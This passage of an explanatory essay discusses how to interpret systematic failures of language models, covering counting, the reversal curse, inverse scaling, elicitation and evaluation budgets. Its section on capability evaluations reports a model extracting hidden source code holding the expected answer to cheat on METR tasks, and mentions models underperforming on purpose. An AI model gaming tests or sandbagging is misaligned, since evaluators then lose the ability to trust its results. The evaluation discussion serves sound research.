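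Yang and Wang then wrote 80 new designs and asked some models only whether the beam or disc could reach the stated load or speed. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams it received. Neither rejected a possible design. But when Yang and Wang required a full answer to the same questions, with a single status, and gave an explicit rule about when to decline, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs and Gemini accepted six of the 20.

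The shorter question shows that Opus 5 could tell a possible beam from an impossible one. A researcher who had seen only the full answers might have concluded that it couldn't. But the shorter question doesn't show what the model had worked out during any particular full answer, because the two were separate calls.

Yang and Wang tested several explanations for the failure and found little support for most of them. The original text left one assumption about the beams unstated, but stating it raised Opus 5's rejections only from none to five of 20. The model also rejected more designs when the question asked for more valid answers. It should have rejected fewer if it had been accepting impossible designs to avoid throwing away the other answers, which were still valid. Changing the wording or giving each answer its own status helped on the original beams but did not consistently help on new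 designs.

Access to Python made no detectable difference either. In 22 of the 28 impossible designs that Opus 5 accepted with Python, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. A program could supply the step that GPT-4 might have been missing in the scrambled-alphabet dispute, but in these 22 cases Opus 5 already had the right calculation and failed to act on it.

The sceptics' point applies again, since an engineer needs a model that reports an impossible design without being asked separately. Opus 5 could judge feasibility but did not reliably use that judgement, so it is false to say that it can't recognise an impossible design. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores, so the failure was not common to all language models, although the test was narrow, with only two kinds of design.

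### When "cannot" is justified

Failures can justify the word "cannot", but it takes more than a low score. A good case would meet most of these conditions:

1. The claim names the system and the conditions. "This model cannot do it in one reply without running code" is testable. "Language models cannot reason" covers systems nobody has tested, and abilities the test did not involve.
2. The questions have correct answers, and the grading accepts them. River Crossing with six pairs failed this condition.
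3. The model passes a control with the same auxiliary demands. For the Tower of Hanoi, a researcher could put 1,023 moves in the prompt and ask the model to copy them in the required format. If it copies them perfectly but can't produce them itself, neither the length nor the format is to blame.
4. Reasonable help doesn't fix the failure. Researchers should try clearer wording, worked examples, repeated attempts and a longer chain of thought, without doing the task for the model.
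5. The model does no better than a system without the ability. The image classifiers were near chance at judging whether shapes were the same. Claude's 100 correct moves with ten discs are far beyond chance, so the failure there was one of reliability.

The fourth condition can be hard to apply, because a model may improve slowly and only with a great deal of computation. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models 115 tasks of increasing complexity in following formal rules. A simpler task might be to check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Scores fell as the rules became more complex. They rose with extra computation without levelling off, but making the models reliable would have taken an impractical amount of it. Dong and colleagues therefore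 attribute the failures to inefficiency rather than an absolute limit. The difference may not matter to a user with limited computation, but anyone making a claim about what a model can do should state it.

A mathematical proof can support a stronger claim than any number of failed tests. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer immediately. But the proof covers only that condition, and a model that can write intermediate steps can in theory solve more problems with each step it adds.

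A probe can show that a model still encodes the correct count when it answers wrongly, but a probe that doesn't find the count is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

By these standards, the evidence against the image classifiers is strong, but the scrambled-alphabet test did not show that GPT-4 was incapable of analogy. *The Illusion of Thinking* supports the claim that several reasoning models in 2025 could not reliably write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions without running code, even with the method in the prompt. That claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and a copying test could still show that part of this failure came from the length of the list of moves.

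## How far does the lesson of one failure reach?

In one experiment, Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted a list of ten common words in all 20 attempts. With eleven words, it was right only once in 20 attempts. This evidence concerns one model and one way of asking, so it doesn't show that language models in general can't count, that they will fail wherever counting matters, or that later models will have the same trouble.

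### Seven models and one counting task

The result comes from *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt showed a list in brackets and asked for the number of items as a single integer. The lists had 3 to 15 items and were of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings. There were 20 lists of each kind at each length.

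The table shows how often each model was right on the longer lists of common words.

| Model | 10 items | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 75% | 20% | 95% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 80% | 95% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 65% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50% | 30% | 100% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
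| OLMo 2-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models from the same family did not always make similar errors. Qwen 2.5-32B often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd, such as 12 for 11, while Qwen 2.5-72B mostly counted too high. Llama's wrong answers were almost all too low. OLMo's were also too low, but they clustered on a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. A smaller Gemma model gave the same mid-range number for most long lists, so it was sometimes right by chance.

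Researchers usually blame counting errors on the input. Tokens may split words in ways that hide the items, or the model's attention may be spread too thinly over a long list. Under either explanation, we would expect models to fail in much the same way, and under the first, we would also expect items made of more tokens to be harder to count. Random strings took about four times as many tokens as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the input may still play some part.

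Ait Hou and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the point where each model was about to answer. When a model was wrong, its probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes fitted to shuffled counts. In two Qwen models and Gemma 2-27B, the logit lens showed the correct digit scoring higher than the wrong one in the middle layers, but lower near the end. The models therefore seem to represent the correct count internally but lose it in the late layers.

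The probes are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. They show that a formula can extract the count from the model's internal states, but this doesn't establish that the model's last layers can do the same. A probe fitted only to lists of up to ten items predicted about 9.9 for every longer list and was never right, so it had not found a general measure of quantity. Common words also usually take one token each, so the prompt gets longer as the count rises, and a probe could do well from the prompt's length alone. To rule that out, the same probe would have to work on lists whose items vary in their number of tokens.

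If the fault lies in the last layers, a change there might correct it. The researchers multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, halving and reversing its contribution. This corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5-32B's errors on the longer odd-length lists and 25% of Qwen 2.5-14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma 2-27B's. They had classed all three models as making the same mistake because all three did better on even-length lists than odd-length ones.

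Gemma may be making a different mistake. In the table, its accuracy on common words is high at ten items and close to zero at every greater length, rather than alternating between even and odd lengths. Its most frequent wrong answer was also 10. A model that tended to answer 10 would do better on the even lengths in this test without any general preference for even numbers.

The adjustment did not really repair Qwen 2.5-32B either, since it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues' rule for predicting which models would respond to the adjustment also failed on the first new model they tried, Mistral Small. The rule predicted almost no effect, but the adjustment corrected 28% of the model's errors.

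Changing the instructions helped much more. When prompted to write out the items before giving the number, Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo were each right at least 97% of the time on lists of 10 to 15 items. So they can count lists of this length, but not reliably if they have to answer straight away.

### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is another failure that depends heavily on conditions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small set of new text about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Some facts put the name first, and others put the description first. They then asked about each fact in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest version of GPT-3. For the last column, the researchers used the model without fine-tuning and put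 the fact in the prompt, after three worked examples.

| Order of the fact | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order | Reverse order, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The model showed no sign of favoring the correct name on the reversed questions. In one run, the average log-probability of the correct name was −10.47, slightly lower than the −10.28 for a name chosen at random. Larger models did no better, and adding paraphrases, more facts, or other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help.

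The last column shows that GPT-3 can infer "B is A" from "A is B" if "A is B" is in the prompt. It has trouble when it has to use a fact that it learned in training. Without that column, a reader could easily conclude that GPT-3 can't make the inference at all.

The evidence from facts about real people is less clear. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, correctly giving Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When asked about the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This gap may be partly because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap. People also find it harder to recall things such as the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as GPT-3's.

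### Why the direction matters

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out, this amounts to splitting the probability of a text into a product:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name therefore trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that if a simplified model is trained on facts in only one order, the weights that would lead from the description back to the name stay at zero, so the correct name gets the same score as a wrong one. GPT-3's log-probabilities fit this result well.

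Models might also fail because they don't understand that some relations are the inverse of others. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models on invented families. If the training text says that A is the father of B, the question "Who is the son of A?" reverses the relation but still puts A before B. Under the best training conditions, the models answered over 95% of such questions correctly, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the question put B first. They had learned how "father" and "son" are related, but still had trouble producing A when given B.

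Next-token prediction doesn't make reversal impossible, however. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each person a single, unique symbol instead of a multi-token name. After training on many facts in both orders, models of the standard design learned to reverse other facts that had appeared in training in only one order. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the correct answer first. Wang and Sun suspect that ordinary models represent a person differently when reading the name than when predicting it, and so don't connect what they learn in the two cases.

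### Attempts to lift the curse

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed copy. These models did far better on reversed questions.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in. After this training, a model that reads text in both directions scored 86% on reversed questions about the invented celebrities, and an ordinary left-to-right model scored 45%. Standard training left accuracy near zero. The gains disappeared when training never required the models to fill in the name.

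Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had stored each fact as a single piece of knowledge that works in both directions. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found nothing distinctive about the relation between them. They conclude that the models had probably stored the reversed fact as a second, separate entry. Their probe could have missed a more complicated link, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model has learned the general principle just because it now gives the right answer.

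Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes gives models a slight ability to reverse facts too. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds.

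In more recent models, the gap is much smaller for real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked which facts each model could reproduce when given the preceding text. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce this way, it recalled 82.9% without thinking when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. With thinking, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

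On multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model could pass the multiple-choice test with the forward connection alone. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model only has to recall where Oasis first played. Thinking may help in the same way, by letting the model list several bands and check each one.

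GPT-3 scored 0% on invented facts that it had seen in only one order. GPT-5 scored 74% on facts from Wikipedia, many of which also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so its score doesn't show that the original problem has gone away. In 2026 Coda-Forno and colleagues still found almost no reversal after standard training on new facts, although they used a much smaller model than GPT-5.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

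On some tasks, larger models make more mistakes than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. In 2022 researchers offered prizes for examples. In one winning task, the model has to write a familiar saying with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" as the last word. Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", presumably because they had memorised the saying better. Ian McKenzie and colleagues described the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

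Most of those trends did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion weights and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four of the eleven tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved with size. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to attempt the wrong task, such as completing the saying, while only the largest can ignore it. The "depth charge" illusion, which Paape found growing with size in models of up to 12 billion weights, might also reverse in larger ones.

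One kind of error can also become more common because another has become rarer. Calderon and colleagues report that as Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of Wikipedia facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. Failures to recall stored facts then made up a growing share of the errors. The larger models had more facts to recall, so a researcher who counted only recall failures might wrongly conclude that they had become worse.

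Longer reasoning has mixed effects too. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025). Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details, such as a probability added to a question about how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but relied too much on how a problem was framed. Yet thinking nearly closed GPT-5's reversal gap, so the effect of longer reasoning on one kind of error doesn't generalize to all errors.

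### What became of "strawberry"

In 2024 many chatbots answered that "strawberry" has two r's instead of three. The usual explanation, that models receive tokens instead of letters, is incomplete, because GPT-4 could spell almost any word that formed a single token. Ait Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ayan Datta and colleagues in which models computed the correct number of letters in their early and middle layers, then suppressed it in the late ones. The counts in the list experiment were lost in much the same way.

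OpenAI used the "strawberry" question to demonstrate o1 in September 2024, and o1 got it right. But in August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, users posted conversations in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Success on one word had not carried over to a very similar one, at least when GPT-5 answered quickly.

Like the car wash question, "strawberry" is now too famous to be much use as a test. To find out whether a current model can count letters, a researcher would do better to pick words and letters at random, and to ask for both an immediate answer and one that spells the word out first. As with the lists, a model might succeed only when it spells the word out.

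### Childish errors beside a famous proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, Claude Opus 5 had accepted nearly all of Yang and Wang's impossible steel beams.

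The proof probably came from a version of Claude other than Opus 5, and the newer Opus 5.5 rejected every one of those beams. But the two results are close enough in time to refute the common argument that a system which fails on a question a child could answer can't be capable of advanced reasoning. A person who can't count to eleven won't prove theorems, because people learn easy things before hard ones. Language models don't have to acquire abilities in that order, so the proof also doesn't guarantee that Claude will get easy questions right.

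Narrower claims about unreliability survive the proof. In mathematics with a computer checker, a model can afford to be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model gets a difficult step right in 1% of attempts, and the checker rejects every wrong attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 99.3%

Someone who asked the same model once, without a checker, would have a 99% chance of getting a wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system with the same ability can do outstanding work in one setting and be useless in another. The proof also doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

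### Which failures people see

Most people hear about a model's mistakes from someone who thought them worth sharing. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million easy questions in a week and it gets 0.1% of them wrong. That is 10,000 mistakes, and the ten funniest may spread widely. A chatbot that was wrong a hundred times as often might also produce ten famous screenshots. Readers can learn from the screenshots that such mistakes happen, but almost nothing about how often.

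Adversarial search, in which researchers look for questions that a model gets wrong, has a similar effect. It can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail 20% of a large set of questions, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the first model failed, that model will score 0% on the new test and the second will score about 80%, even though they are equally accurate on the full set.

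Selection can also make a remedy look better than it is. Ait Hou and colleagues first tried their adjustment to Gemma on just eight errors, and it appeared to correct about 69% of them. They later used all 112 of Gemma's errors on the longer odd-length lists of common words, choosing the best layer on one half and measuring its effect on the other. The correction rate fell to 5.5%, and they attribute the earlier estimate to selection bias.

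A failure that researchers deliberately searched for can still be good evidence about how a model works. Gurnee and colleagues looked for text that would disrupt Claude's line breaks and found that @@ did, which supported their account of how Claude counts characters. One repeatable case may be enough to show that a mechanism exists. But to estimate how often a model fails, researchers have to define the set of questions they care about before they see any answers, then sample from that set.

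When a model stops making a famous mistake, we learn equally little about whether it will still make similar ones. As with the published Alice problem, it could pass because it has learned the general skill or because it has learned only the answer.

### Sotala and Nesov on optical illusions

Kaj Sotala made a stronger version of this point in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Sotala described a range of failures and wrote that AI companies might fix them as soon as they read about them. Sotala argued that even if a later model passed every test in the post, that would be no evidence at all that it was closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with new problems as flexibly as people can.

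In one of the tests, the model has to slide six pieces around a three-by-three grid into a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared, although it had "double-checked" the solution several times. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it the shortest, but 15 moves are enough. When Sotala instead began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method. Sotala then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

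Other failures occurred when Claude was writing fiction. It suggested that two federal agents with full legal authority pose as health and safety inspectors to get into a hospital. It also had a character touch an object in her jacket pocket after she had left the jacket in a closet. Sotala thinks the model often applies a stereotyped pattern without taking the actual problem into account, and compares this to planning to play video games during a power cut. Sotala argued that such failures were strong evidence that AGI would need new breakthroughs, and was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change this.

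Vladimir Nesov replied that these failures might be like optical illusions. People have learned to allow for visual illusions, but the models' errors seem baffling because they occur in text and are new to us. Nesov added that people benefit from evolution and a lifetime of feedback, while a model has little chance to discover its own blind spots. On this view, even a severe failure might be a problem of perception that a model could learn to work around, most plausibly through feedback from long reasoning training.

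Sotala thought an illusion suggested a "weird edge case", whereas these failures seemed to be "at the core of the way LLMs reason". Sotala admitted having no rigorous argument for this, only a strong intuition from using the models a lot.

The two views overlap, because a failure can be unusual and still come from ordinary processing. The Müller-Lyer illusion is an unusual case, but many vision scientists study it because they think ordinary sight produces it. The list-counting errors also fit both descriptions. They seem to come from the way some models normally produce an immediate answer, and they disappear when the model writes out the items first.

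Later in the exchange, Sotala assumed that Nesov was right and asked how reasoning models might avoid the failures. A model could check that it had followed each instruction, and keep checking whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted something earlier. Claude could often correct a mistake once someone pointed it out, so it might only need to learn to prompt itself. Sotala's confidence that reasoning models would not help fell from 70% to "something like 30% at most", and Sotala edited the post to say so, but still expected AGI to take at least a few more breakthroughs.

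Comments on the post also show that "no evidence at all" was too strong. On the day OpenAI released o4-mini, a commenter reported that it had found a valid 15-move solution to the sliding puzzle. OpenAI can't have trained the model on a post that had just appeared, so this success was at least some evidence of a more general ability. The commenter suspected that o4-mini had written a search program, as the older o1 did when someone else tried it. If so, the success shows the model could choose a suitable tool, but not that it could keep track of the pieces by itself.

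Sotala also expected models to keep improving at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, while "failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or to generalise beyond those subjects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has refuted the prediction about novel results, but it doesn't settle whether models can generalise, because a computer could check the proof. Fiction would be a better test, since no program can reliably detect when a character reaches into the pocket of a jacket she left in a closet.

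## What should capability evaluations do with systematic failures?

A capability evaluation can test whether a model can do a task under the best conditions anyone can arrange, or whether it does the task reliably in ordinary use. The first matters most for dangerous tasks, and the second for people who depend on the model's answers. A systematic failure can be strong evidence that a model is unreliable even when it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

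In a hypothetical example, a model tries each of five programming tasks 20 times in ordinary use and 20 times with good tools, a careful prompt and plenty of time.

| Job | Successes in ordinary use | Successes under the best conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fix a crash | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Speed up a slow program | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Find a hidden security flaw | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
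| Exploit the flaw | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The model can do four of the five jobs, since it did each of them at least once. It can fix the crash even though six attempts failed, but a user would get a bad fix 30% of the time. Only renaming a variable looks reliable. With expert help, the model finds a security flaw in 3 of 20 attempts, which is too few to depend on, but an attacker can keep trying until one works. Readers can't tell any of this from the model's average in ordinary use, which is 35%.

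### What passes and failures can establish

A genuine pass sets a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model finds a security flaw, later failures can't show that it was unable to find it. A failure sets an upper bound only for the elicitation used, meaning the prompting, tools, sampling and training that testers used to bring out the model's best performance. If the same model never exploits the flaw in testing, it might still do so with a better prompt.

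A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed sometimes, even if the conditions stay the same. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. This is 5% when p is about 0.14, so 20 failures aren't enough to rule out a success rate of 10% with 95% confidence.

Passes can mislead too, if the model guessed, had memorised the solution or cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, found cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure,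 as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

A model that copies the expected answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task. Counting the attempt as a failure therefore makes sense when estimating a lower bound on the model's capability, but is misleading when estimating an upper bound.

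An upper bound also requires tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, and Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

### Which failures should count?

METR (2024) published guidelines for dealing with failures during elicitation. Evaluators first improve the model's prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. They sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

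| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count a success |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and count any failures that remain |
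| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks and count any failures that remain |

If a model keeps failing in mostly the same direction, that is one sign that the failure is spurious and caused by the model's habits. For example, one added instruction may correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are. But if its estimates of how many tokens an approach will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR classes the failure as real. By this rule, systematic failures are often weaker evidence of a missing ability than scattered ones.

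But errors that consistently go in the same direction aren't always easy to fix. Models consistently recommended walking to the car wash, and most of the instructions Li and colleagues tried on similar questions didn't reliably help. METR's definition partly accounts for this, because it counts a failure as spurious only if the fix works on nearly all tasks. If a prompt helps a model notice hidden requirements but also makes it invent some, evaluators can detect the tradeoff by scoring questions in pairs.

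METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It also warned in its guide to its evaluation resources that evaluators using the method can overestimate a model's capabilities if they mistake real failures for spurious ones.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to 20 times more training compute would have. The protocol tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix egregious failures, provide suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. It also tells them to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

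### Failures caused by a small budget

In July 2026 AISI studied 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, comparing the time people take on each task with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve it. According to The Decoder's summary, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Token use rises much faster than task length, so a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which evaluators need for an upper bound on capability.

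One cybersecurity task, "The Last Ones", takes an expert about 20 hours. No tested model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could solve the task with more tokens. Longer runs can be affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a good estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each, which raises the total cost.

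McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied the effect of such limits with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They tried larger token budgets, repeated submissions, and context compaction, which condenses a long transcript so that the model can keep working. The Decoder reports that extra compute helped newer models far more than older ones, so a small budget can also hide progress between generations. Repeated submissions help only when there is a way to tell which attempt worked, such as a computer checker in mathematics.

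AISI advises always interpreting a model's cyber risk in light of the compute budget testers used to estimate it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### When "the model cannot do this" can support a safety decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on the grounds that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The usual controls for a claim of inability still apply, but the developer also has to show that determined users are unlikely to get much further than the testers did. METR's and AISI's guidance suggests that this requires at least the following:

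1. **Conditions that match the threat.** If outsiders could obtain the weights, testers should consider what further training could achieve. If many people will use the model, testers should assume that some of them will find better prompts.
2. **A stated budget.** The report gives the tokens, attempts and tools that the model had, and shows whether its score was still rising when the budget ran out.
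3. **An explanation of the failures.** METR asks researchers to read every test run in which the model fell short of the best score and describe what went wrong. An outside reviewer can then check the transcripts for spurious failures.
4. **A safety margin.** Developers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that their margin covers the gains they expect from later elicitation.
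5. **An attempt to prove them wrong.** Ideally, another team tries to raise the score significantly.

The other team's attempt is better evidence than the developer's declaration, which depends on what the developer knows. A low score is also uninformative if the model underperformed on purpose, so testers need to check for that separately. A developer who can't meet these conditions may still have good reasons to release the model, such as strong safeguards, but shouldn't rely on the claim that the model lacks the ability.

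### Tests designed for people

As another check on elicitation, METR's guidelines recommend confirming that a model passes nearly all the easiest tasks and fails nearly all the hardest. A low score on the easy tasks suggests a problem with the test. This check is useful, but language models and people often differ in which tasks they find harder. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences undermine many of the tests that researchers borrow from schools and universities.

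A teacher can't ask a pupil about every possible poem, but a few questions usually show whether the pupil understands what a haiku is. This works because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define the form wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake.

Let f(x) be 1 if a person accepts x as a correct definition or example of a concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct set of judgements. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds for every way in which people might understand the concept:

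if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

If a set of questions catches every way that people misunderstand a concept, a person who answers them all correctly understands it. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that people never do, so it could answer all the questions correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

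"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. But the mathematics requires only that every misunderstanding a model might have leads to at least one wrong answer on the test. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person would, and the test would still detect it if the model defined them wrongly.

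To look for potemkins, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the researchers had the model classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't.

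The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Only the classification rate is doubled, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, and 40% of the writing and editing questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the researchers see such contradictions as a sign that models hold incoherent versions of a concept. Incoherence can't explain all the errors, because DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. It may have consistently misunderstood the concepts or consistently disagreed with the graders.

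In a separate, automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. In one example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then didn't accept its own answer. Overall, models failed this consistency check 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to get a rate of 0.62. They call this rate a lower bound because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But occasional grading slips also raise the rate, so it isn't a lower bound on lasting misunderstandings.

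### Objections to the potemkin results

The most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. The argument relies on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* makes the related point that exams don't always reflect students' true abilities. If people can also define a concept without understanding it, the definition question isn't a valid test of human understanding either, and the errors don't reveal a misunderstanding peculiar to models.

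Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, which improved later results only modestly. But they credited a model with understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time on each question would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Their definition of understanding also allows no slips, since a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*.

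Some of the questions are also odd. One in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online copy of the benchmark, tests the IKEA effect, which is people's tendency to overvalue things they have made themselves. The question is based on a post by a woman whose husband won't eat a cake she baked, and the model has to write a line of dialogue that makes it obvious the effect is absent. GPT-4o's line was about how little the husband valued her work, which misses the point, but it would be useful to know how many people would do better.

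In another question, the model must turn a story about two people dressing for a date into a symmetric game, where swapping the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. The original game is asymmetric only because, when both dress up, one gets 2 and the other gets −3. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both of them 2 and kept the other payoffs equal, which seems correct, but the answer is marked wrong in the data. We can't infer much about the other answers from one doubtful grade, but it is a good reason to read failures before counting them.

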